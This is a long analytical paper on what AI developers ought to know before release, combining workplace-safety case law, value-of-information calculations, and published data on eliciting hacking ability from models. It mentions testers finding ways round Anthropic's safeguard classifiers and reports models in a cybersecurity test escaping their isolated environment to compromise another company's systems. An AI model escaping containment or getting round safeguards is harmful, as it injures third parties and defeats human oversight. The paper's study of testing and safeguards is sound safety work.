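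*R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011) deals with how precisely an employer must foresee a danger. A worker at a sweet factory in Poole climbed into a machine to unblock it and died. His instructions required him to isolate the machine first, and the company argued that his decision not to do so was inexplicable and that it could not have foreseen it. The court heard the case together with an appeal by the waste company Veolia, whose agency worker died while picking litter beside a road. According to New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011), a lorry hit the Veolia van behind him and pushed it into him. Veolia blamed the lorry driver.

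Both companies lost. *Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011) explains that the court accepted, following *Baker*, that foreseeability helps to decide whether there is a risk at all. But the employer needs to foresee only the risk, such as a worker being crushed in the machine, not the sequence of events that leads to it. Lord Justice Hughes said that the 1974 Act in effect requires employers "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". Foreseeability matters mainly to the employer's defence, because it affects which precautions were reasonably practicable.

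Whether a risk is foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. It is easy to foresee that a worker may be crushed, but not that a particular worker will ignore his instructions on a particular day. The broad description is right for deciding whether an employer should have thought about a danger. It is less helpful for deciding how hard the employer should have looked, because almost any accident is foreseeable if described broadly enough.

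### What would a proper assessment have revealed?

*Allison v London Underground* (2008) concerned a train driver who was injured because of the shape of a lever. Latona Allison worked on the Jubilee Line, where drivers pushed and twisted the spring-loaded lever for four or five hours a shift. She had small hands and rested her thumb on its bevelled end. In 2003 this inflamed a tendon, and she could no longer work as a driver.

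London Underground had consulted ergonomists, who study how equipment fits the human body, when it designed the train. Fidderman reports in *Employers must base training on risks they ought to foresee* that they mostly discussed the seat and armrest. Two experienced drivers had suggested the bevel for comfort. The bevel had not injured anybody before Allison. The company had trained drivers in how to hold their wrists but not their thumbs.

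The trial judge found the training adequate because it dealt with the risks that the company had foreseen. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lady Justice Smith held that the company had to train drivers for the risks it ought to have known about, meaning those it would have known about after a suitable and sufficient assessment. It had a duty to investigate the risks of its operations and take professional advice where necessary. The company already knew that such levers could cause strain injuries, so it should have asked an ergonomist about this one.

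The company's own expert had testified that an ergonomist who examined the handle would have recommended changes. The trial judge doubted that an ergonomist would "necessarily" have noticed the problem with the thumb, but Smith said the judge should have asked whether an ergonomist would probably have done so. A court following *Allison* therefore works out what a proper assessment would have involved, what it would probably have found, and what the employer should then have done.

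Smith also said that an employer may not refuse to train its staff on grounds of cost. The duty to train, like regulation 3, has no "reasonably practicable" limit. Her remark is weak support for the view that an employer must pay any price for an investigation, because she required professional advice only "where necessary" and asking an ergonomist to look at a handle is cheap.

Eight years later, the Supreme Court unanimously approved Smith's approach in *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (Lords Hodge and Reed, 2016). Miss Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, injured her wrist when she slipped on an icy path in December 2010 on her way to a terminally ill client. Her employer, Cordia, knew that carers fell on ice. Its carers had reported about four such accidents a year since 2005, and 16 in 2010.

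A 2005 assessment had nevertheless rated the risk "tolerable", on the basis that harm was "highly unlikely". The next assessment, in July 2010, did not expressly mention bad weather. Neither assessment considered anti-slip attachments for shoes, although these were cheap, and Royal Mail and several councils already supplied them. In an American study, elderly people who wore one brand had 90% fewer falls.

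Cordia had breached regulation 3 and had been negligent. In the full judgment, available from The National Archives, the judges explained that a proper assessment would have led Cordia to the attachments. They added that an employer can be negligent through "failure to seek out knowledge of risks which are not in themselves obvious". The judges did not need to go that far, because Cordia knew about the ice and had failed to look for the remedy.

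London Underground also had a clue, since it knew about strain injuries in general. Both employers could have found the answer by consulting an expert or reading published research. These cases are strong authority against a duty holder that ignores a warning and skips a cheap enquiry, but much weaker authority on how much to spend when there has been no warning or the enquiry is expensive.

*Allison* also creates a risk of hindsight bias. An expert who knows which part of the handle hurt the driver's thumb can easily say she would have noticed it. Ball-King (2020), in *Risk-based Regulation in the UK*, sees a "real danger" that psychological factors will affect how courts judge the earlier risk when they sentence a company after an accident. One safeguard is to ask the expert what a normal examination covers before telling her about the injury.

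Since October 2013, workers have generally been unable to sue for compensation over a breach of regulations such as regulation 3. But the Law Society of Scotland's *Making safety work* points out that, under *Kennedy*, courts can still use these regulations when deciding what a careful employer would have done. Breaching them also remains a criminal offence.

### Constructive knowledge

A duty holder's constructive knowledge is what it ought to have found out. The idea is older than the duty to assess. In *Stokes v Guest Keen and Nettlefold (Nuts and Bolts) Ltd* (1968), a worker whose clothes had been soaked in mineral oil every day for years died of scrotal cancer. His employer knew of the danger but had neither warned its workers nor arranged regular medical examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick judged the employer by what it knew or ought to have known. An employer must keep reasonably up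 to date with developing knowledge, and one that knows more than most may have to take extra precautions.

Australia has put constructive knowledge into its definition of "reasonably practicable". The model Work Health and Safety Act is a text that every Australian state except Victoria has adopted, with some local changes. Section 18 defines "reasonably practicable" as what a duty holder could reasonably have done at the time, after weighing all relevant matters. It lists five:

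1. how likely the hazard or risk is to occur
2. how much harm it might cause
3. what the duty holder "knows, or ought reasonably to know" about the risk and ways of reducing it
4. whether ways of reducing the risk are available and suitable
5. after all this, what those ways would cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, publishes guidance on the section. The rail regulator, ONRSR, adapted that guidance for a rail safety law with almost identical wording. ONRSR's *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) explains that a duty holder ought to know what a reasonable person in its position, such as another company in the industry, would know. The duty holder can learn this by consulting workers, experts and other companies, studying past incidents, and reading technical standards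 and published scientific literature. ONRSR also expects it to look for hazards before an activity begins and to consider how several hazards might combine.

Cost comes last so that a company does not start with a budget and then look for risks that fit it. ONRSR accepts a cheaper, less protective option only where the extra cost of the better one is grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. The statute is a little looser because it makes gross disproportion only part of the question of cost. ONRSR says the law has no precise disproportion factor, and offers the figures from the Sizewell B inquiry as a starting point.

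The fifth matter covers the cost of reducing a risk, such as the price of better brakes, but does not naturally cover the cost of finding out whether the brakes are bad. That cost belongs to the third matter, where the standard is what the duty holder ought "reasonably" to know. Like the British text, the Australian text therefore does not apply gross disproportion directly to the search. A company could argue that an investigation is itself a way of reducing risk, but the section considers cost only after the company has assessed the risk.

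Discussions of this test often cite two decisions of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, both made under earlier or separate state laws. *Slivak v Lurgi* (2001) concerned the duties of a company that had designed a structure, after a worker was injured while assembling it. Justice Gaudron summarised the older cases, including the rule that a court must judge what was reasonably practicable by what was known at the time. That rule protects a designer from hindsight, as Asquith's test protects a mine owner. The case did not settle how much research a designer must do, and section 18 goes further than her summary by adding what the duty holder *ought* to have known.

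In *Baiada Poultry v The Queen* (2012), a chicken processor in Victoria had hired contractors to catch and transport its birds, and a worker died during loading. The High Court set aside Baiada's conviction because the trial judge had not properly asked the jury to consider whether the company could reasonably have left safety to experienced contractors. Baiada could have done more, but that alone did not prove it had broken the law. The court did not hold that hiring a specialist is always enough, nor did it decide what Baiada ought to have known about a hidden danger.

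### Precautions first or targets first?

Some Australian engineers, prominently Richard Robinson of the Melbourne consultancy R2A, argue that SFAIRP and ALARP are different tests. In their view, people who use ALARP start with the hazard, estimate the risk, compare it with a target and stop when the risk is low enough, whereas people who use SFAIRP start by listing every possible precaution and ask why it would be unreasonable to take each one.

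Suppose a railway crossing has an estimated risk of one death in 2 million years and the company's target is one in a million years (the figures are invented). An engineer who works to the target does nothing, because the crossing already meets it, but one who starts by looking for possible precautions notices that a £500 mirror would let drivers see approaching trains, and fits it.

ONRSR replies that the two approaches "generally both call for the same tests". It encourages companies to set risk criteria, especially an upper limit on the risk they will accept, but a company must still reduce a small risk if it reasonably can. It also warns companies to be careful with ALARP guidance written for other countries or laws. ONRSR is right about the law. British regulators also say the duty continues below their targets, so a British company would have to consider the mirror too.

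The bad habit the engineers describe is real, though, and it is especially harmful where risks are hidden. An estimate leaves out any hazard the company has overlooked, so looking harder can push the estimate above the target. A company that works only to the target is therefore better off not looking. Starting with precautions weakens this incentive, but somebody still has to think of trains failing to stop before they can add an automatic brake to the list.

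### What should the developer have known?

Suppose both systems applied to AI developers as they do to other employers. A developer asks its new model to break into a practice network. It gives the model a basic scaffold and ten attempts, all of which fail. By then, other researchers have published work showing that similar models display much more ability when given a better scaffold and a hundred attempts. The developer releases the model without special safeguards, and an intruder uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The developer says it did not know the model could do this.

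Under *Tangerine*, the developer did not need to foresee this intruder or this hospital. It was testing for break-ins, so it had foreseen the general risk.

The published work shows that ten failed attempts with a basic scaffold are poor evidence, and because it was published, the developer ought to have known that. *Kennedy* supports this conclusion, since Cordia could have found the research on anti-slip attachments. ONRSR's guidance supports it more directly by including scientific literature in what a duty holder ought to know. A company that builds advanced models could hardly argue that such companies do not read research on testing them.

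The published work does not prove that *this* model could break into a network. To decide whether to treat the developer as knowing that it could, a British court would follow *Allison* and ask what a proper assessment would probably have found. The court would have better evidence than the court in *Allison* had about the handle, because the developer can keep a copy of the model and an expert can repeat the test. To avoid hindsight, the expert should use only methods that were available before the release and should set the number of attempts in advance.

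The number of attempts could decide the case. Suppose the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts with the better scaffold. Fifty attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one success, so they would probably have missed the ability. A hundred have a 63% chance, so they would probably have found it. The developer had constructive knowledge of the ability if the court thinks a hundred attempts were needed, but not if it thinks fifty were enough. The papers used a hundred, which is some evidence of what was reasonable but is not conclusive.

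The developer might have breached regulation 3 by relying on an assessment it should have known was weak, even if the better test would probably have found nothing. In that case, the breach would not have caused the harm, which would matter in a claim for compensation.

The developer could answer that the published models were too different from its own. That is a fair point if they were much more capable, but not if they were less capable, because a method that brings out hidden ability in a weaker model gives good reason to try it on a stronger one. Under *Stokes*, the developer's own unpublished results also count. If its engineers had already seen better scaffolds greatly improve an earlier model's performance, the developer knew more about the risk than had been published.

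If the developer had instead paid an outside evaluator to run the ten attempts, *Baiada* would help it argue that relying on a specialist was reasonable. The argument would be weaker if the developer had itself chosen the cheap test, or if its own staff had read the papers and said nothing.

The answer changes if the better method first appeared after the release. The developer could not have known of it then, just as the company in *Marshall* had no known way to find slickenside. But once the method appeared, the developer would have reason to suspect that its assessment was no longer valid, and regulation 3 would require a review.

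This case is fairly easy because the method was public and a hundred attempts cost little. Suppose instead that matching the published work would have taken three months and £5 million. A British court would have to decide whether an assessment without that effort was "sufficient", and an Australian court whether the developer ought "reasonably" to have found out. *Allison* and *Kennedy* are little help with either question, because the employers in those cases could have learned what they needed from an expert's visit or an afternoon's reading.

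## How much is one more test worth?

A test of an AI model, unlike a pit prop, protects people only if its result changes what the developer does. A developer deciding whether to spend £5 million on a more thorough assessment therefore has to ask what it would do differently after each possible result, and how much better off everyone would be. It can't simply compare the cost with the harm its model might do.

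### Putting a price on information

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a measure for this called the value of information. In a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard argued that a measure of information should take account of consequences. Communications engineers measured information by how improbable a message was, so news that you had lost everything on the stock market carried as much information as equally unlikely news that you were having whale steak for supper. Howard instead imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an unknown fact, and asked how much a decision maker should pay for the answer.

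The mathematics was already available. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, defined two quantities. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most that anyone should pay the clairvoyant. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the most that anyone should pay for a real test, which may be wrong. Let *a* be the action a developer chooses, *s* the truth about its model and *L*(*a*, *s*) the total cost that results, including any harm. E stands for an average weighted by probability, and minₐ for the lowest figure that any action can achieve. In terms of costs, the definitions are

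EVPI = minₐ E[*L*(*a*, *s*)] − E[minₐ *L*(*a*, *s*)]

EVSI = minₐ E[*L*(*a*, *s*)] − E[minₐ E[*L*(*a*, *s*) | *z*]]

where *z* is the test result. Both start from the expected cost of the best choice the developer can make now. For EVPI, the developer subtracts the expected cost if it could learn the truth before choosing. For EVSI, it subtracts the expected cost if it could see the test result, revise its probabilities and then choose. The test is worth running if its EVSI exceeds its price.

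A test result that doesn't change the original choice has no value. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) apply this to companies that evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A company gains nothing from an evaluation, and loses what it spent on it, if it can't repair the agent, has fixed its repair schedule in advance, or would make the same repair whatever it found.

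No test can be worth more than perfect information. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) therefore recommends stopping a search of a large document collection once even perfect information would not justify the cost of reading another document. But a high expected value of perfect information (EVPI) doesn't show that any particular test is worth running, because the available tests may be too weak to change the decision.

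### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing the model without safeguards will cause £2,000 million of harm. Safeguards cost £40 million and remove 90% of the harm. A test finds the capability 80% of the time if it is there, and never gives a false positive. These figures are invented, and the amounts below are in £ million.

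Without the test, the expected harm from releasing the model unguarded is 5% of 2,000, or 100. Safeguards cost 40 and reduce the expected harm to 10, for a total of 50, so the developer should install them.

The test has a 4% chance of finding the capability, in which case the developer installs safeguards at a cost of 40 and the remaining harm is 200. There is a 96% chance that the test finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, that result reduces the chance of the capability from 5% to about 1.04%. Safeguards would then reduce expected harm by only 18.75, less than their cost of 40, so a developer that weighs costs and benefits equally leaves them out.

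| Test result | Probability | Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Total multiplied by probability |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capability found | 4% | Yes | 40 | 200 | 9.6 |
| Nothing found | 96% | No | 0 | 20.8 | 20.0 |
| **Overall** | | | | | **29.6** |

The test lowers the expected total from 50 to 29.6, so it is worth 20.4. Perfect information would be worth 38, because in the 95% of cases where the model is harmless, the developer would save the 40 it spends on safeguards.

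But expected harm rises from 10 to 28, with 20 coming from models that pass the test despite having the capability and 8 from harm that gets past the safeguards. On average, the test saves 38.4 in safeguards and adds 18 in harm. On this reckoning, the developer should pay for the test, even though the saving comes from protecting people less after a clean result.

### Adding a disproportion factor

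Now suppose the law requires the developer to multiply the benefit of safeguards by 3, a factor within the range that British regulators use. After a clean result, safeguards would remove 18.75 of expected harm. Three times that is 56.25, which exceeds their cost of 40, so the developer must install them. It must also install them if the test finds the capability, or if it never runs the test. The test is therefore worth nothing, because its result can't change what the developer must do. This is true for any factor above about 2.13.

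The results change if the model has a 1% chance of having the capability before testing. Safeguards on an untested model would then reduce expected harm by 18. With a factor of 1, the developer can leave them out, and expected harm is 20. If it runs the test and installs safeguards when the test finds the capability, expected harm falls to 5.6. With a factor of 3, the developer must install safeguards on the untested model, because their benefit counts as 54 after tripling. A clean test result reduces that benefit to 3.6, or 10.9 after tripling, so the developer may then remove them.

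| Chance of the capability | Factor | Safeguards if untested | Safeguards after a clean result | Harm if untested | Harm if tested | Value of the test |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1 | Yes | No | 10 | 28 | 20.4 |
| 5% | 3 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | No | No | 20 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| 1% | 3 | Yes | No | 2 | 5.6 | 36.1 |

The last column counts harm at its plain money value. If harm counted three times over, as it does in legal decisions about safeguards, the test in the bottom row would be worth 28.9 instead of 36.1.

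A test can therefore be valuable and still increase the risk. It reduces harm only if the developer would otherwise have released the model without safeguards. If the developer would have installed safeguards anyway, the test saves money but can only leave harm unchanged or increase it. A court that treated testing as a precaution, like a pit prop, would find that it removes risk in only one of the four cases.

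Raising the disproportion factor can also increase or decrease the test's value. Going from a factor of 1 to 3 makes the test worthless if the developer starts at 5%, but more than doubles its value if the developer starts at 1%. With a factor of 1, the test leads to more safeguards if the developer starts below 2.2%, leads to fewer between 2.2% and 10.2%, and makes no difference above that. With a factor of 3, the boundaries fall to 0.74% and 3.6%.

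### What makes a test useful

At 5% and a factor of 3, the test is worthless because it misses one dangerous model in five. It would have to catch about 86% of dangerous models before a clean result could justify removing the safeguards. False alarms matter much less. Suppose testers give the model strong hints, and the test then flags 99% of dangerous models but also 30% of harmless ones. If a model fails the task even with the hints, the chance that it is dangerous drops below 0.1%, and the developer may leave out the safeguards. This test is worth 25.7 and raises expected harm only from 10 to 10.9.

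*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with cheap tests of this kind. One of its examples, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw even with this hint is unlikely to manage a real attack. If the model succeeds, it may have done so only because of the hint, so a regulator could ask for more realistic and expensive tests, such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

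Mougan and colleagues propose weighing each evaluation's burden against its "informational value", meaning how much it reveals about a risk. They developed this approach in workshops that the European Commission's AI Office held on how much testing EU law can fairly require, and they call the weighing an open challenge. In decision analysis, by contrast, the value of information is how much it improves a decision. The test that finds 80% of dangerous models reveals a great deal, since a clean result cuts the probability that a model is dangerous by almost four-fifths, but at a factor of 3 it does not improve the decision at all. A regulator could start by asking which results would change the safeguards.

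A clean result may also be much weaker evidence than in the example, where it is only a fifth as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 prompts in which the model never gives a harmful answer. This result is 77% as likely from a model that gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 as from one that does so for 1 in 2,000. It would lower the developer's 5% probability that its model is dangerous only to about 3.9%, and the developer would keep its safeguards even with a factor of 1. If both rates were ten times as high, the same result would be only 7% as likely from the worse model, which is strong evidence.

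Two tests can be valuable together even if neither is worth running alone. Suppose the developer runs the original test twice and the two runs miss dangerous models independently, so that together they find 96% of them. At 5% and a factor of 3, two clean results would justify removing the safeguards, and the pair is worth 34.5 although either run alone is worth nothing. A developer that considered only one test at a time would never run the first. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026), which uses a similar rule to decide when software should stop running checks and act, acknowledges this weakness.

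Howard found the same effect in an example about a company bidding for a contract. The company knows neither its own costs nor the lowest rival bid. If the figures are scaled so that the company expects a profit of £27,000, learning its own costs would be worth £1,000 and learning the rival bid £27,000. Learning both would be worth £29,000, which is £1,000 more than the sum of the two.

But real tests are rarely independent. If two tests use the same poor scaffold, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed. A test that uses a different method is likely to add more than a repeat of the first.

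The value of information also suggests that a developer deciding about safeguards needs precision mainly around the probability at which its decision changes, which in the example is 2.2% with a factor of 1 and 0.74% with a factor of 3. If the developer is sure that the true figure is well above or below that point, it can stop testing even though its estimate is rough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) instead proposes ending a language model evaluation where the estimate is already precise enough, and moving the effort to rare events and to tasks at the edge of the model's ability. That is a good way to measure a model, but a decision about safeguards may not need that much precision.

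### Who would want to run the test?

The sums above add the developer's costs to the harm that other people suffer. Suppose instead that the developer pays for testing and safeguards but for none of the harm. With a 5% chance of the capability and a factor of 1, the test would save the developer 38.4 in safeguards, so it would pay up to that much for a test worth only 20.4 overall. At 1%, the test would add 0.3 to the developer's safeguard costs, so it would prefer not to have the result, even though testing would spare other people 14.4 of harm.

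A developer in this position has an incentive to run tests that would let it remove safeguards and avoid tests that would make it install them. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation weaken this incentive by making the developer bear some of the harm, but they probably don't remove it.

In standard decision theory, free information never makes a decision maker worse off, because they can always ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can have negative value for a very cautious decision maker who has to act on it. Similarly, a company that cares only about its own costs may prefer not to look for dangers, because under safety law it can't ignore the ones it finds.

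The rule for untested models therefore has a large effect on a developer's incentive to test. A developer has a reason to test if it must guard any model that it has not shown to be safe enough, but a reason not to if it may release an untested model unguarded.

### Assuming the danger instead

A developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous can install the safeguards a dangerous model would need and release it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below that threshold not to need them.

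Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model needed the protections, but could not rule it out. The company therefore installed them as a precaution and kept testing, and said it might remove them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

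Anthropic explained in its announcement that, under the policy, the higher standard applied both to a model that had reached the threshold and to one not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it, so a developer's doubt counted in favour of safeguards. Anthropic could release Opus 4 before finishing a difficult investigation, and further testing could save it the cost of unnecessary safeguards.

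That burden was apparently modest. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. The classifiers needed what Anthropic called "moderate" extra computation and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

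A test is worth less when safeguards are cheaper. If safeguards in the worked example cost 15 instead of 40, the developer would keep them after a clean result even with a factor of 1, since they would still remove 18.75 of expected harm, so the test would be worthless. Assuming the danger without testing for it also becomes more attractive when testing is slow. With the original figures and a factor of 1, a test would not be worth waiting for if the delay cost more than 20.4. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, which is when assuming the danger is most useful.

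Safeguards can replace only part of the testing. Anthropic needed tests to learn that Opus 4 was close to the threshold, and to conclude that the model did not need the even stricter protections of ASL-4. At the same time, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower ASL-2 standard because that model had improved less in the relevant areas. Without tests, Anthropic would have had to apply the same safeguards to both models.

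A developer also has to know which danger to guard against. Anthropic's classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, so they would not have guarded against an undiscovered ability to break into computer networks. A real developer would also have to test how well its safeguards work, because the 90% figure in the worked example is an assumption. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways round its classifiers. They and other testers found a small number of potentially effective ways, which the company says it knew how to fix. A developer that assumes its model is dangerous therefore needs to do less testing of the model's capabilities, but more testing of whether its safeguards would stop an attacker.

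### What the calculation leaves out

The worked example covers one model and one decision, but a test can also help with later models. Suppose the testers run the test that was worth nothing at a 5% chance of a dangerous capability and a factor of 3, and in doing so learn how to raise its detection rate from 80% to 90%. If the next model has the same 5% chance, the improved test will be worth 29.2. A developer that counted the whole cost of this work against the first model would not do the work.

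Some tests are useful without affecting a release. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a debugging task that helps developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent, even if the weakness is too minor to delay the launch. The paper still recommends that every evaluation have a clear role in some decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends that developers design evaluations around the decisions that will depend on them. This is good advice, provided that "decision" includes what to fix and what to study next.

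The value of a result also declines with age. Zhang and Esposito studied a deployed AI agent that interviews job applicants, using human ratings of 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. The agent's reliability changed noticeably even between recorded software updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old estimate was as large as the biggest change they had observed after an update, though they warn that the five-week figure is imprecise. In their model, the best interval between evaluations is roughly

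√(2*c* / *κq*)

where *c* is the cost of each round, *q* how fast the agent's reliability drifts and *κ* how expensive errors in the estimate are. If each round costs four times as much, the company should test half as often. The formula suits a product that changes all the time better than a model whose weights stay fixed, although better elicitation methods can make a clean result on a fixed model out of date too.

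A test may also expose a danger that nobody was looking for. Raiffa and Schlaifer's method starts from a list of the possibilities the decision maker considers, so it assigns no value to discovering something that isn't on the list. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The incident revealed a hazard in the models but also harmed another company, and the worked example includes neither effect.

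The most serious weakness is the starting probability of 5%, which is a judgement because nobody can measure the chance that a new kind of model has an undiscovered ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) called estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and warned that a limit on acceptable risk could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

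The example shows how much a company could gain by understating the chance that its model has the capability. With a factor of 3, a developer that reports a 5% chance must keep its safeguards whatever the test shows. If it reports 3%, it may remove them after a clean result, and the test appears to be worth 28.2. But if the true chance is 5%, expected harm rises from 10 to 28. An estimate that is two percentage points too low can therefore cancel the effect of a disproportion factor of 3.

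A cautious developer could work with a range of probabilities instead, and remove safeguards only if a clean result would justify doing so even at the top of the range. If its range were 1% to 5%, it would keep the safeguards after a clean result on the original test, which would waste up to £40 million if the model were harmless. To justify removing them even at 5%, it would need a test that misses no more than about one dangerous model in seven.

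## What does extra elicitation find, and what does it cost?

The worked example used an invented test and detection rate. Between late 2025 and December 2026, evaluators published real figures for what extra testing finds and costs, mostly for computer hacking. Extra elicitation on an existing test often reveals more ability, and costs from a few dollars to a few hundred dollars per attempt. Building a new test, or measuring what people can do with a model's help, costs far more.

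Researchers already knew that first tests understate what models can do. In 2024, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the AI evaluator Apollo Research observed that models often succeed with tools or a scaffold at tasks they fail without them. The newer studies measure how much more a model can do, and some also report the cost.

### More computation

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, raised those limits. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about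 $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

AISI also estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, that figure rises from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models when the token limit rises from 2.5 million to 50 million. The 14 hours is probably an extrapolation, since AISI says the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, but the direction is clear. AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. One of its practice networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model broke in using fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every attempt at 10 million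 would have recorded no successful break-in, even with the best of these models.

The gains vary widely in other subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens on five public tests and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from more tokens, which is in points on its own scale.

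| Test | Subject | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from more tokens | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
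| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns come from the same attempts, so they overlap and can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Extra tokens helped little on the two software tests because testers already allow so many.

### More attempts, more training and better scaffolds

Letting the model answer repeatedly helped on all five tests, but the size of the gain could depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when testers told the model whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they did not. Whether a safety test should include this feedback depends on the threat. An intruder knows at once whether a break-in has worked, whereas someone following a model's laboratory instructions may not learn of a mistake for days.

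These gains are also somewhat inflated, because McFadyen and colleagues counted the best answer in each attempt. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) measured the effects of repeated attempts and fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B, a small model with public weights, using a set of hacking puzzles called NYU CTF Bench. The original model solved 2.0% of the puzzles on one try and 3.0% within two. After fine-tuning on synthetic records of agents working through such puzzles, it solved 7.7% on one try and 9.6% within two. A tester who gave the original model one try would therefore have seen it solve about a fifth as many puzzles as the fine-tuned model solved within two.

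Both second tries added less than the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ would suggest. With *p* = 0.02 and two tries, the formula gives 4.0%, but the observed rate was 3.0%. For the fine-tuned model, it gives 14.8%, but the observed rate was 9.6%. The formula works for a single task with a fixed chance of success. Across a set of tasks, a model tends to solve the same easy ones again, so the average rises more slowly. A developer that plans its testing by applying the formula to an average success rate will therefore overestimate how much extra tries add.

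Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques like fine-tuning in 2023 and found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The public evidence on scaffolds is thinner. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* records AISI's view that scaffolding remains a key factor in improving the best systems' capabilities, but gives no figure. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, ranked 18 models by the threat they posed and published the ranking alongside its own security product. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that a cheap attack tool was enough to undo the ranking. In its study with Irregular, AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. So a developer that wants to know what a better scaffold would reveal has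 little choice but to build one.

### Do the returns flatten?

On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. Doubling the limit from 2 million takes 2 million extra tokens and doubling it from 50 million takes 50 million, so the same gain takes 25 times as many extra tokens at the higher limit.

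A very small cost can still be small after a 25-fold increase. Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks five times each at $10 an attempt, and doubling the token limit doubles the cost. The first doubling would add $5,000, and ten doublings would bring the total to about $5 million. Testing does eventually become expensive if the developer keeps raising the limit as returns flatten, but the published tests stopped long before that point.

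Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to fall as the token limit rises and more attempts succeed, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that will fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. The cost there is a good estimate of what an attack would cost an intruder who wants to save money, but it is a poor place to stop testing for ability. In an invented example, attempts cost $2 and succeed 10% of the time at one limit, and cost $10 and succeed 30% of the time at a higher one. The cost per success rises from $20 to $33, but a tester who chose the lower limit would miss two-thirds of the successes available to an intruder with more money.

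McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if its slope at the highest limit tested is below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate the slope as

*g* = (*y*(*cap*) − *y*(*cap*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where *y* is the score and *cap* the highest limit. By this measure, all ten models they examined on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. All six models on HealthBench had flattened before 16,000.

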